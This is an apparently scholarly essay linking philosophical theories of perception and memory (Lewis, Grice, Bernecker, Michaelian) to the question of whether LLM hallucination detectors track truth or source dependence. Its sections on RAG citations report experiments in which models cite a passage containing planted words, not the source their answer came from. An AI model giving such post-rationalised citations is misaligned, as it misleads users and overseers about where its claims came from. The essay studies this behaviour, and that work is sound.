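One might reply that the scene caused these experiences in the wrong way. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, had already argued that seeing an object requires a causal link to it. Suppose a clock is on a shelf and it looks that way to someone, but only because an expert is stimulating the person's cortex. If the impression stayed the same after someone removed the clock, we would say that the person hadn't been seeing it. Or suppose a mirror hides one pillar and reflects an identical one, which appears to stand where the hidden pillar does. The viewer is right that a pillar stands there, but sees the reflected one.

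Grice also saw that people don't perceive everything that causes their experience. If several torches light several objects on a dark night, each torch affects how one object looks, but the viewer may not see the torches. Grice used an example to specify the right kind of causal link. A person perceives an object if it contributes to the experience in the way that a hand does when someone looks at it in good light. The ordinary concept of seeing doesn't include an account of how this happens, which is left to specialists to work out.

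Lewis takes this as a demand for the standard causal process, and objects that it would exclude people who plainly see. A minority of people might turn out to have visual systems that work on different principles, as AM and FM radio do, and nobody would conclude that they were blind. A prosthetic eye, with a camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain, would let a blind person see without the usual route through the retina and the optic nerve. We could widen the "standard process" to include these cases, but to decide what to include we would already have to know which processes allow seeing. Grice is a little more flexible than Lewis suggests, since he offers the hand as an example of what is sufficient and imagines asking a specialist to compare human eyes with a strange creature's sense organs. But the specialist would need to know in what respect the two must be alike, and Grice does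 not say.

Counting how often someone's experience matches the scene doesn't distinguish seeing from hallucinating either, as the artificial eye with the loose wire showed. If God cured a blind man for the last instant of his life, the man would see for that instant. Someone whose random hallucinations matched the scene for a long time, by an extraordinary coincidence, would still be hallucinating.

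### Matching other scenes too

Lewis's answer is that we should look at what would have happened if the scene had been different. Write $E(s)$ for the experience that a scene $s$ would cause. The person sees if there is a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that

1. $E(s)$ closely matches $s$ for every scene $s$ in the class, and
2. $E(s) \neq E(t)$ whenever $s$ and $t$ belong to different subclasses.

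Lewis includes the second condition because he regards seeing as a capacity to discriminate, and an experience with very little content could match many different scenes without helping the person tell them apart.

The table applies this test to a person facing a sunlit valley. The last row is a case Lewis finds harder, in which a censor stands ready to produce the same experience whatever the scene.

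| | Actual scene: sunlit valley | If it had been a sunlit street | If it had been the valley at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthetic eye, with its wire in contact | Sunlit valley | Sunlit street | Dark valley |
| Light meter and electrodes | Sunlit valley | Sunlit valley | Nothing |
| Working eye with a censor | Sunlit valley | Sunlit valley | Sunlit valley |

Scoring these experiences on truth would not distinguish them, because they are all the same in the first column. Checking whether the scene affects the experience isn't enough either. In the light meter case it does, because the valley would vanish from the person's experience at night. But a street would also have looked like a valley, so changes in the experience don't correspond to changes in the scene.

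Origin, in the sense useful here, therefore means that if the scene had been different, the output would have changed to match it. Origin is thus also defined by accuracy, but across a range of possible scenes, whereas truth is accuracy about the actual scene. An output can have either one without the other. The light meter gives a true experience without the right kind of dependence on the scene. Lewis also imagines someone who has to do business with Martians but can't stand the sight of them, and so has a hypnotist make every Martian look like a nice black cat. This person's experience is badly wrong when a Martian is in the room, but it would match any scene without Martians. Truth and origin are still related, since a system whose outputs hardly ever matched the scene would fail the test for origin. Lewis leaves open whether people could see by means of systematically wrong experiences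 if they knew how to translate them.

Dependence also comes in degrees. The class of scenes can be larger or smaller, with more or fewer subclasses, and the match can be more or less close. It may be unclear whether someone with a crude prosthesis or partial blindness sees. The class also doesn't have to include every scene. A person can see perfectly well even if a powerful laser beam in the scene would have blinded them instantly. Anyone who wants to label experiences as simply external or internal has to draw a line on these scales.

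The direction of the dependence also matters. In another of Lewis's cases, a person hallucinates at random while a fast computer monitors their brain, predicts each hallucination a few seconds ahead and lights up a screen in front of them to match it. The experience always matches the screen, but the person doesn't see the screen, because an earlier brain state causes both. If someone changed the picture on the screen, the hallucination would stay the same.

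This case separates reliability from origin more clearly than the laboratory evidence on PRM does. These experiences are always right as long as the computer is running, so a monitor for present reliability should pass them, but a monitor for origin should not. The loose wire is a less useful case because the eye is reliable whenever the wire makes contact.

### The idle censor

In the last row of the table, the person's eye is in perfect condition and the valley causes the experience in the normal way. If the scene had been any different, the censor would have produced the experience of a valley anyway. Since the scene is a valley, the censor does nothing. The person is hallucinating by Lewis's test, because they can't tell any scene from any other by sight. Lewis accepts this result but admits that the case closely resembles genuine seeing.

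Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, calls it a clear case of seeing and reports that the great majority of people consulted agreed. According to Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat*, Bruce Le Catt was Lewis's cat, so the objection presumably came from Lewis.

Most of the theory survives the objection, which concerns the intermediate stages between the scene and the experience. Suppose the censor checks the scene first but can intervene only after a signal has entered the optic nerve. If the scene had been a street, the nerve would have carried a street signal, and the censor would have overridden it. But if a street signal had somehow appeared in the nerve while the valley was still there, the censor would have found nothing to correct in the scene and stayed idle, and the person would have experienced a street. The signal therefore depends on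 the scene and the experience depends on the signal, even though the experience doesn't depend on the scene. Le Catt calls this *stepwise* dependence and proposes that it is enough for seeing. This revision works only if the censor is separate from the visual mechanism. If it is part of the mechanism, Le Catt thinks that neither intuition nor the revised theory gives a clear answer.

Le Catt's version seems better for questions about origin, because we want to know what produced the experience, and an idle censor produced nothing. Lewis's version better describes the person's ability to tell scenes apart. The choice matters in practice. An experimenter who swapped the valley for a street would find no change in the experience, because the censor would step in, and might conclude that the valley had played no part in it. A source can therefore produce a result on its own and still fail a swapping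 test if there is a backup. This might happen when a language model has both memorised a fact and read it in the prompt.

### Memories that are right by luck

An apparent memory can also match the past without depending on it. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) describes two such cases. The first, taken from McKay and Kinsbourne, is an imagined patient with no access to the facts of his own life. Asked his age, he makes up an answer that happens to be correct. The second, Bernecker's own, is a hypochondriac who seems to remember having had thyroid cancer. He has little or no evidence for this, but he did have it, undetected. Both are true confabulations, but the patient presumably once knew his age, whereas the hypochondriac never knew about the cancer, so his memory had no earlier knowledge to preserve.

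A memory can match the event, the person's original experience of it, or both. Bernecker calls the first match truth and the second authenticity, and holds that remembering requires both. If someone misperceives an event and retains the misperception perfectly, the result is authentic but false, so Bernecker doesn't count it as remembering. This is the memory equivalent of a faithful falsehood.

As with vision, a causal link to the event isn't enough to make an accurate apparent memory a case of remembering. In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, Michaelian (2016) describes a man, Jones, who witnesses an accident involving a red car but stores no memory of it. The police set up a roadblock, so Jones walks home by a different route and stops at a hypnotist's office on the way. The hypnotist gives Jones a false memory of having seen an accident with a red car outside his office that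 day. What Jones then seems to remember is accurate, and the accident caused it, but he isn't remembering the accident.

Bernecker's remedy closely follows Lewis. A person confabulates when what they seem to remember doesn't depend on how they represented the matter in the past. In genuine remembering, a different past representation would have led to a correspondingly different memory. Bernecker is inclined to accept strange causal routes if they preserve this dependence over a wide enough range. He considers a hypnotist who would make a man believe he had been in a certain accident only if it had really happened. If the hypnotist checked only this one fact, the arrangement would resemble the light meter. If the hypnotist would have supplied a matching memory of whatever had happened, it would be more like a prosthetic eye.

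Another of Bernecker's examples is less clear than he suggests. Jane is severely depressed and convinced that nobody likes her, and her memory turns every friendly meeting into an unfriendly one. Jennifer does show dislike for her, and Jane later seems to remember this. Bernecker denies that she remembers it, because she would have had the same memory if she had thought at the time that Jennifer liked her. But Jane's bias works like the censor. It would have altered the record of a friendly meeting, but it may have left the record of this one unchanged. If stepwise dependence is enough for seeing, it should be enough for remembering too. Jane would then remember Jennifer's dislike, provided that the bias is separate from the process that preserved the memory.

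### Retained information or reliability

Philosophers disagree about whether remembering requires any link to the original experience. The traditional causal theory, as *Remembering the Personal Past* explains it, requires a memory trace that the experience left, that has lasted ever since, and that helps produce the memory. Robins distinguishes two errors on this basis. Misremembering distorts retained information, while confabulation is entirely fabricated. In a case of misremembering, someone studies a list containing "hospital", "sick" and "nurse" and later recalls seeing "doctor", which wasn't on it. The person must have retained the theme of the list to make that mistake.

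Robins's classification uses two conditions, accuracy and retained information. Remembering meets both, misremembering meets only the second, and confabulation meets neither. Accuracy without retained information is *relearning*, as when someone forgets an event, reads about it in a diary and repeats what the diary says. The classification has no suitable category for the patient who guesses his age correctly. He is accurate but uses no retained information, so he would count as having relearned his age, although nobody told him. Baysan (2018), in *Memory, Confabulation, and Epistemic Failure*, objects that such conditions for confabulation are also too broad. A state can lack any real event, any match and any causal link without being a confabulation, which he says also requires a failing in the person or in their memory system.

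In Michaelian's simulation theory, remembering is a way of imagining the past, and it differs from confabulation in that the process is reliable. The patient confabulates because his answer came from an unreliable process, even though that process happened to produce a correct answer. The person who recalls "doctor" misremembers, because a reliable process happened to produce a wrong one. Michaelian argues that this reliability needn't come from a stored record of the event. People can't retain information from an event that hasn't happened yet, but they may still imagine the future fairly reliably by drawing on what usually happens, and they could imagine the past in the same way.

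Michaelian also argues that retained information isn't sufficient for remembering. Suppose Smith's memory is malfunctioning and invents most of what he did yesterday, but a real trace contributes the fact that he talked to his wife. By coincidence, the invented topic and place of the conversation are also correct. Smith isn't remembering the conversation, even though a trace influenced what he seems to remember. This is a good objection to a theory that requires only some retained information, but it has less force against a test of dependence, because we can apply that test to each part of the memory. Smith would have reported the same topic even if the real one had been different. His memory of talking to his wife may depend on the past even though the rest doesn't.

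Bernecker objects to the reliability account that if memories reliably match past events and no causal link is responsible, the match looks like a remarkable coincidence. Michaelian (2018), in *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*, replies that the theory can accept that most memories use information from the original experience. It claims only that an individual memory can occur without such information. Information from the original experience explains much of memory's reliability, and general knowledge and memories of other events explain the rest.

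The dispute is easiest to see in *boundary extension*, in which people remember more of a scene than they saw. The added part is usually a good prediction of what lay just outside their view. Bernecker uses it as an example of a reliable confabulation, which can't exist on Michaelian's account. Michaelian answers that boundary extension is a normal feature of healthy memory, so calling it confabulation would mean that a large share of ordinary memories are confabulations. But suppose someone remembers more of a hedge than they saw, and the hedge did continue. They would have remembered it the same way if the hedge had stopped at the edge of their view, because they never saw what came next. The added detail is true and comes from a reliable process, but the memory doesn't depend on that part of the hedge. Similarly, always guessing that a person was born in Shanghai is reliable in a population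 where nearly everyone was, but the guess doesn't depend on where that person was born.

### What a monitor of memory judges

Michaelian argued in 2016 that causal theories can't tell true confabulation from relearning, since neither involves the right link to the past. Bernecker replied that relearning isn't a memory error. People who relearn something take the information in again, and they usually know it. If they later think they remembered it, they are mistaken about where the information came from. Michaelian conceded in 2018 that this defence partly succeeds. A causal theorist who drops relearning from the list of errors can recognise the same outcomes as the reliability theorist, including true confabulation, so the existence of true confabulation can't show which theory is right.

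The concession led Michaelian to give monitoring a larger role. People who confabulate often produce implausible memories and fail to notice that anything is wrong. Michaelian therefore separates the process that produces an apparent memory from a second process that accepts or rejects it. The second process can't check the past directly and can only detect features that tend to go with reliable retrieval. Michaelian therefore counts its verdict as correct if it is right about whether the retrieval was reliable, whether or not the memory is true. The table compares this standard with scoring the verdict by whether the memory is true.

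| What retrieval produces | Correct verdict by the memory's truth | Correct verdict by the reliability of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| A true memory from a reliable process | Accept | Accept |
| A false memory from a reliable process | Reject | Accept |
| A true memory from an unreliable process | Accept | Reject |
| A false memory from an unreliable process | Reject | Reject |

By this standard, a person who rejects a true confabulation has monitored it correctly, even though they give up a true belief. An unreliable monitor might reject a confabulation by luck, and a reliable one might occasionally let one through. Michaelian's classification has sixteen outcomes, because retrieval and monitoring can each be reliable or unreliable in general, and accurate or inaccurate on a given occasion. He doesn't think unreliable monitoring is strictly necessary for confabulation, since someone whose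 monitor catches most of the bad memories still produces them.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Suppose half of a person's memories come from a reliable process that gets a share $p$ of them right, and the other half come from an unreliable process that gets only $1-p$ right. A monitor that always identified the process correctly would have an AUROC of 1 by Michaelian's standard. If we scored it on truth instead, its AUROC would be

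$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p.$$

The first term covers pairs in which the true memory came from the reliable process and the false one from the unreliable process. The second term gives half credit for ties, where both memories came from the same process. The perfect monitor would score 0.9 if $p = 0.9$, but only 0.6 if $p = 0.6$, which would make it look poor.

Memory also seems to need a monitor for origin, which is different from reliability. In "lost in the mall" experiments, people imagine a childhood event that never happened and later take what they imagined for a memory. Robins treats these cases as typical confabulations. Michaelian (2016) classifies them as errors of *source monitoring*, because the people imagined the event properly and only later mistook it for something they had experienced. If one of them really had been lost in a mall as a child, what they seemed to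 remember might be true, but they would still be wrong about where it came from.

Bernecker and Michaelian also disagree about whether anyone can test for dependence. Bernecker suggests testing for it by manipulation, because if one thing depends on another, changing the second should change the first. Michaelian objects that this works only for memories in general. To test a particular memory, someone would have to travel back in time, change the original experience and see whether the memory came out differently. Reliability is easier to estimate, just as a person can learn from long use whether a coffee machine is reliable. This practical advantage doesn't show that reliability is what makes something a memory. Boundary extension would also score well on an estimate based on how often memories turn out to be accurate, but the score wouldn't show where the extra details came from. Language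 models mostly avoid the time travel problem, because an experimenter can run the same model again with one document changed.

### Single memories and memory in general

Andonovski (2021), in *Causation in memory*, separates two claims that causal theorists usually make together. The first is that every memory needs an appropriate causal link to a past experience. The second is that such links explain why memory in general is reliable. If someone keeps winning the lottery, information about the numbers is probably reaching them somehow, but any one of their winning guesses could still have been luck and not depended on that information. Bernecker's argument from remarkable coincidence therefore supports the second claim but not the first. Andonovski makes the same criticism of a 2020 argument by Markus Werning, which starts from the correlation between memories and events.

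Showing that each accurate memory had some causal link to the past would not be enough either. Someone who has forgotten an event may describe it correctly because they read about it in a diary, but they have relearned the event, not remembered it. Theorists can deny that each memory needs a causal link and still accept that such links explain memory's general reliability, a position Andonovski calls weak post-causalism. Strong post-causalists also reject that explanation of reliability.

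In *A Virtue Theory of Memory (Error)*, Michaelian (2021) says that his earlier account didn't fully recognise the role of luck in failed remembering. This luck resembles that in Gettier cases, where someone has a justified belief that is true only by accident, such as when they read the right time from a stopped clock. In the theory of knowledge, similar problems led some philosophers to replace reliabilism with virtue reliabilism, which asks, roughly, whether a belief is true because of the believer's ability. Michaelian proposes a theory of memory modelled on virtue reliabilism.

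This brings the reliability account closer to Lewis's question, because it addresses why this particular memory is accurate and not only how often similar ones are. But it doesn't restore the link to the original experience. Openshaw and Michaelian, in *Reference in remembering*, still say that on theories like theirs, remembering depends only on the reliability or proper functioning of the system that produces it. The hedge beyond the edge of view could therefore still count as remembered, if the memory of it was accurate because the memory system is good at completing scenes. A test of dependence would exclude it, because the person never experienced that part of the hedge.

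## Correct statements that the source does not support

Someone who remembers more of a hedge than they saw may well be right about the part they didn't see. Programs that summarise text also add correct details that aren't in the text. A BBC article described a speech to the European Parliament by "Mr Juncker", and a program called BART summarised it with a sentence about "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) point out in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that neither his title nor his first name appears in the article, but both are correct. The additions are hallucinations in the source-relative sense but not the factual sense, so whether a detector should flag them depends on which sense its builders used for the labels.

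### How often additions are true

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured separately whether summaries were supported by their source and whether they were true. For each of 500 BBC articles, they used a one-sentence summary by a journalist and one by each of four programs. Annotators marked any words that the article did not support, then used the article and outside sources such as Wikipedia to judge whether the programs' unfaithful summaries were true. In another example, a fifth program correctly added the year to "2016 London mayoral election", which the article did not give, but the same sentence described the campaign of a nonexistent Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

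Depending on the program, 73% to 79% of the generated summaries contained something the source did not support, as did 77% of those written by journalists. The journalists therefore score slightly lower on faithfulness than the best program, even though over 90% of that program's unsupported additions were false and the journalists' were presumably nearly all true. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' summaries were true and did not check them.

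Cao and colleagues counted individual names, places, dates and numbers in 800 of BART's summaries. The source articles supported 1,921 of the 2,838 items. Another 862 were unsupported, of which about half (441) were true and the rest (421) were either false or impossible to confirm. The remaining 55 distorted something in the article.

The gap between under 10% and about half arises partly because the two teams counted differently. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so a single invented MP made a summary false even if it also gave the right year. They also counted an unfaithful summary as true only if all three annotators agreed. The two teams studied different programs, so the figures don't show a trend.

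Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, trace true additions to the training data, where human summaries often contain facts missing from the article. They call these cases "not aberrations". This fits the journalists' 77%, since a program trained on such summaries learns to add things.

Cao and colleagues found more direct evidence of where the facts came from. They trained one model on BBC summaries and another on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The BBC model assigned many of BART's true additions a high probability, while the other model assigned them a low one. This suggests that the facts came from the BBC training set and were not lucky guesses like the one about James Frida Zhu's birthplace.

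Their detector used a comparison that resembles a test of dependence. For each item $e$, in a summary whose other words are $c$ and whose article is $S$, they estimated

$$p_{\text{prior}} = P(e \mid c), \qquad p_{\text{post}} = P(e \mid c, S),$$

the probability of the item without the article and with it. False additions tended to have low probabilities both times. True additions and supported items both tended to be likely once the model had the article. The word "Juncker" in the article probably makes "European Commission President" more likely, so the article can help to cause an addition that it doesn't support.

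A simpler detector flagged every item that did not appear in the article. It was right 92.9% of the time about whether the article supported an item, but only 81.3% of the time about whether the item was true. Adding the two probabilities raised accuracy on truth to 91.0% but barely changed accuracy on support (93.1%). Different clues were useful for the two labels, even though the labels agreed on most items.

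### Two formulas for one label

A summarising program is given its source, but many hallucination detectors are tested on general questions with short reference answers that the model is not given. Researchers have a model answer the questions, automatically label each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the reference, and score the detector against those labels. A detector's reported success at finding falsehoods therefore depends on whether the labels correctly mark which answers are false.

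Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote out two rules that such labels might follow. In simplified notation, let $C$ be the set of claims in an answer, $V$ the set of claims specific enough to check, $T$ the set of true claims and $R$ the reference. For a claim $c$, $R \models c$ means that the reference supports it, and $R \models \neg c$ that the reference contradicts it. A label of 1 means "hallucinated":

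$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \text{some } c \in C \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \text{some } c \in C \text{ has } R \models \neg c \text{ or lies in } V \text{ but not in } T$$

The faithfulness rule flags an answer if any part of it lacks support in the reference. The correctness rule flags an answer only if some part of it contradicts the reference or makes a false specific claim, such as a wrong date or name.

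If a question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", the faithfulness rule and the correctness rule both flag "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887". They disagree about correct answers that add true details. When asked which city the River Yarra flows through, one model answered that it was Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference was just "Melbourne", so only the faithfulness rule flags this answer.

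The correctness rule only approximates a test of truth, because it would flag a true answer that contradicted a mistaken reference and does not flag vague falsehoods. Neither the correctness rule nor the faithfulness rule concerns what produced the answer. The faithfulness rule is less closely tied to causal origin here than in summarisation, because the model had no access to the reference and so could not have taken anything from it.

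### Nine hundred answers

Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small models answered each question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the correctness rule, looking things up where the reference didn't settle the matter, and marked 401 of them as hallucinated.

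A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers independently. The two agreed on 271 of them, or 90.3%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. Here chance alone would give about 50%, and kappa was 0.808, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

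The automatic methods agreed with the first annotator much less often. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share, reached a kappa between 0.35 and 0.47, depending on which model wrote the answers. It mostly erred by missing hallucinated answers, 195 of 401, even though Valjakka and colleagues had tuned its thresholds to the human labels. Most of these thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07. Published tests of detectors have used 0.3 or 0.5, which would be far stricter on answers this long. BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, did about as well as ROUGE-L overall, but it both missed hallucinated answers and flagged answers that were not hallucinated.

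An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, made the opposite mistake. Valjakka and colleagues used it to check whether each answer followed from the reference. It flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted and missed only six hallucinated ones. Its kappa was at most 0.053, close to chance. Its judgments of faithfulness may still have been correct, since a full sentence rarely follows from a one-word reference.

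### Asking judges for correctness instead

Researchers also use language models as judges, prompted to label answers. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven such judges. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference did not support or that contradicted it, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. Another asked about factual correctness and stated that a claim does not contradict the reference just by being absent from it. The table adds up each judge's errors over the three sets of answers. A false alarm is an accepted answer that the judge flagged (out of 499), and a miss is a hallucinated answer that it passed (out of 401).

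| Judge | False alarms, faithfulness prompt | Misses, faithfulness prompt | False alarms, correctness prompt | Misses, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

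All seven judges raised fewer false alarms when the prompt asked about correctness instead of faithfulness. The change was largest for GPT-5.4. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers by one of the models. Its kappa for that model rose from 0.021 to 0.619 with the correctness prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, because it already accepted most true additions under the faithfulness prompt. So a more capable judge isn't necessarily closer to the human labels, and two capable judges can apply the same instruction very differently. Llama-3-8B became so lenient under the correctness prompt that it missed well over half of the hallucinated answers.

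The correctness prompt was also longer and included a series of yes/no questions, so the improvement might have come from its structure. Valjakka and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each prompt. Kappa was 0.409 and 0.305 for the two faithfulness prompts, and 0.714 and 0.739 for the two correctness prompts. The definition of a hallucination affected kappa much more than the structure did.

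They also tested whether true additions caused the false alarms. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had another model delete everything except the core answer, without rewriting any words. Two deletions went wrong. For the other 138 answers, GPT-5-mini's rate of false alarms under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The Yarra answer was among those that passed after the deletion. The additions explain much of the problem but not all of it, since 28 answers stayed flagged without them.

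These count as false alarms only under the correctness rule. Valjakka and colleagues did not have people label the answers for faithfulness, so the study can't show how well the strict judges followed the rule they were given. Another weakness is that a length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and most judges agreed with the annotator less on those. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.80 for complete answers and 0.53 for truncated ones.

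### A thousand answers

Suppose researchers fix all of this, so that their labels are perfect for truth. They could still mistake a detector of origin for a detector of truth. Imagine a test with 1,000 answers, some of which depend on a document in the prompt while the model made up the rest:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends on the document** | 600 | 50 |
| **Made up by the model** | 50 | 300 |

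A detector that flags exactly the made-up answers knows nothing about truth. It still catches 300 of the 350 false answers and raises false alarms on only 50 of the 650 true ones, so its accuracy is 90%. For a detector that only says yes or no, with ties counting half, the AUROC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{hit rate} - \text{false alarm rate}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{300}{350} - \tfrac{50}{650}\right) \approx 0.89.$$

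Most people would call this a good hallucination detector. The reverse confusion is also possible, since a detector that flagged exactly the false answers would get the same 0.89 against labels for origin. The scores match because the numbers in the table are symmetrical. The two detectors disagree about only 100 of the 1,000 answers.

Now suppose each cell contains 250 answers. The origin detector flags 250 of the 500 false answers and 250 of the 500 true ones, so its AUROC for truth is 0.5, no better than guessing. The detector is unchanged, and its AUROC for origin is 1 in both tests.

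The counts from BART's summaries show that the problem occurs in practice, although they concern support rather than origin. If we leave out the 55 distorted items and treat every supported item as true, a detector that flagged exactly the unsupported items would catch all 421 items labelled false, but it would also flag 441 of the 2,362 true ones. Its AUROC for truth would be about 0.91, even though more than half of the items it flagged were true.

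An ordinary benchmark gives one score for answers whose truth and origin mostly go together, so the score doesn't show which of the two a detector tracks. A score of 0.85, for example, could come from a noisy detector of truth or an almost perfect detector of origin. To tell them apart, researchers would need enough true answers that the model made up and enough false ones that it took from a document, and they would have to report results separately for each combination of truth and origin.

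### Support without causation

To fill in such a table, researchers have to know which answers depend on a document. Checking whether a document supports an answer is not enough, because some systems write an answer first and then search for a document that supports it. If one of these systems guessed correctly that Zhu was born in Shanghai and then found a biography confirming it, the citation would support the answer, but the biography could not have caused it.

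In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and a model then writes an answer with them in its prompt, which makes it harder to tell whether the answer came from the documents. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have used the document, or it may have already known the answer and picked a document that agreed. The answer and citation are the same in both cases. The paper calls the second case *post-rationalisation*. It considers a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "faithful", which requires only that the document and statement agree.

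Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere built to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. The model answered real search questions using five retrieved passages and cited a passage for each statement. The researchers then copied a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and ran the model again. When the statement reappeared in the new answer, they checked which passage the model cited for it. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if that passage was random, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

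The 57% is how often the model cited passages containing planted words, not the share of ordinary citations that it added after the fact. Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited those passages without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison and used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their example, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. They defined the effect of planting as

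$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted}).$$

Khan and Bhuyan gave the model five passages a separate search program had found. In their main test, they planted the words in a passage the model had not cited. The second term is then zero, because removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The citation followed the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages.

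The comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. Khan and Bhuyan had chosen these passages because the model had cited them, so when they counted any citation of the passage, the rate was 100% without planting and between 79% and 90% after it. When they counted only citations attached to the copied statement, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

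Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to search for information, rewarding them for correct final answers. None was measurably better at resisting the planted words, and one was slightly worse on the web questions. The test would probably have detected a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement is possible. They gave these models fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training, which might have hidden a benefit. Still, one would expect this result, because a model that gives the right answer gets the full reward even if it cites the wrong passage.

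Khan and Bhuyan mention another explanation for the moved citations. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the cartoon summary contained the words of the answer, so citing it could count as following the instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation was plausible. Even if the model was following the instruction, its citation showed where a reader could find the words rather than where the answer came from.

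Neither experiment shows which passage, if any, caused the answer. The model might have taken "Heath Ledger" from the article about him both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. A citation that stays the same might also be a post-rationalisation. A more direct test would be to change the actor named in the article. If the answer changed to match, the article affected it. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger", the original article might still have caused the first answer, with the model's memory as a backup that supplied the name once the article changed, like the idle censor.

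## False statements faithfully taken from a source

Tests of whether a model's answer depends on a document often change a fact in the document, such as the name of an actor. The change makes the document false, so these tests also measure whether the model will repeat a falsehood. A model can also repeat a falsehood it learned in training. In both cases the statement comes from an outside source and misleads anyone who wanted the truth.

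### Does the answer follow the document?

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question about a well-known fact. If the document was "The capital of France is Tokyo", the expected answer was "Tokyo". If it was "Snow melted slowly on the hills", the model had to rely on memory, and the expected answer was "Paris". The researchers instructed the models to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with their stored knowledge. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge. Both the answer and the reported source were as expected in 92% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of document, except that one of the smaller models often refused to answer when the document was unrelated to the question.

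Only the document differed between these runs, so "Tokyo" depends on it in roughly Lewis's sense. The models also gave the right answer when the document was about snow, so the false answer was not a guess to fill a gap in what they had learned.

Researchers can also remove the key information from a document instead of changing it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of contexts that ideally differ only in the information needed to answer a question. A faithful model answers when the context contains that information and says "I don't know" when it doesn't. The paper sorts responses into abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers, and counts an answer as wrong only if it is both false and unsupported by the context. If a document wrongly says James Frida Zhu was born in Cairo and the model repeats this, the answer fits none of these categories, because it is false but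 supported.

Other tests count such answers as successes. FaithEval, as *aiXamine* (2025) describes it, has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. Some contexts don't contain the answer, so the model should reply "unknown", and some contradict themselves, so it should point out the conflict. Others contain a false premise, and the model scores a point by following it. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same standard to summaries, so it counts "water is odorless" as a hallucination if, according to the passage, water has a smell.

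The standard also applies to conclusions. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied texts, counts a step as faithful if the texts support it directly or it follows logically from them. From a supplied statement that Zhu was born in Cairo, a model could conclude that Zhu was born in Africa. That step would be faithful even though it is false and no document states it.

### Measuring use of the document

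Running a model again with a different document takes time, so researchers have looked for signs of document use inside a single run. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measure two things. The first uses *attention heads*, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they take the 10% of document tokens that it attends to most and calculate how similar the model's internal representation of those tokens is to its representation of the word it is producing. This is the external context score, $E$. The other measure uses the *feed-forward layers*, which are thought to hold much of what a model learned in training. Sun and colleagues compare the next word that the model favours before and after each of these layers. A large change gives a high parametric knowledge score, $P$. The hallucination score for each token is

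$$H = \alpha \sum_{l} P_l - \beta \sum_{l,h} E_{l,h},$$

where the sums cover selected layers $l$ and heads $h$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights fitted to labelled examples.

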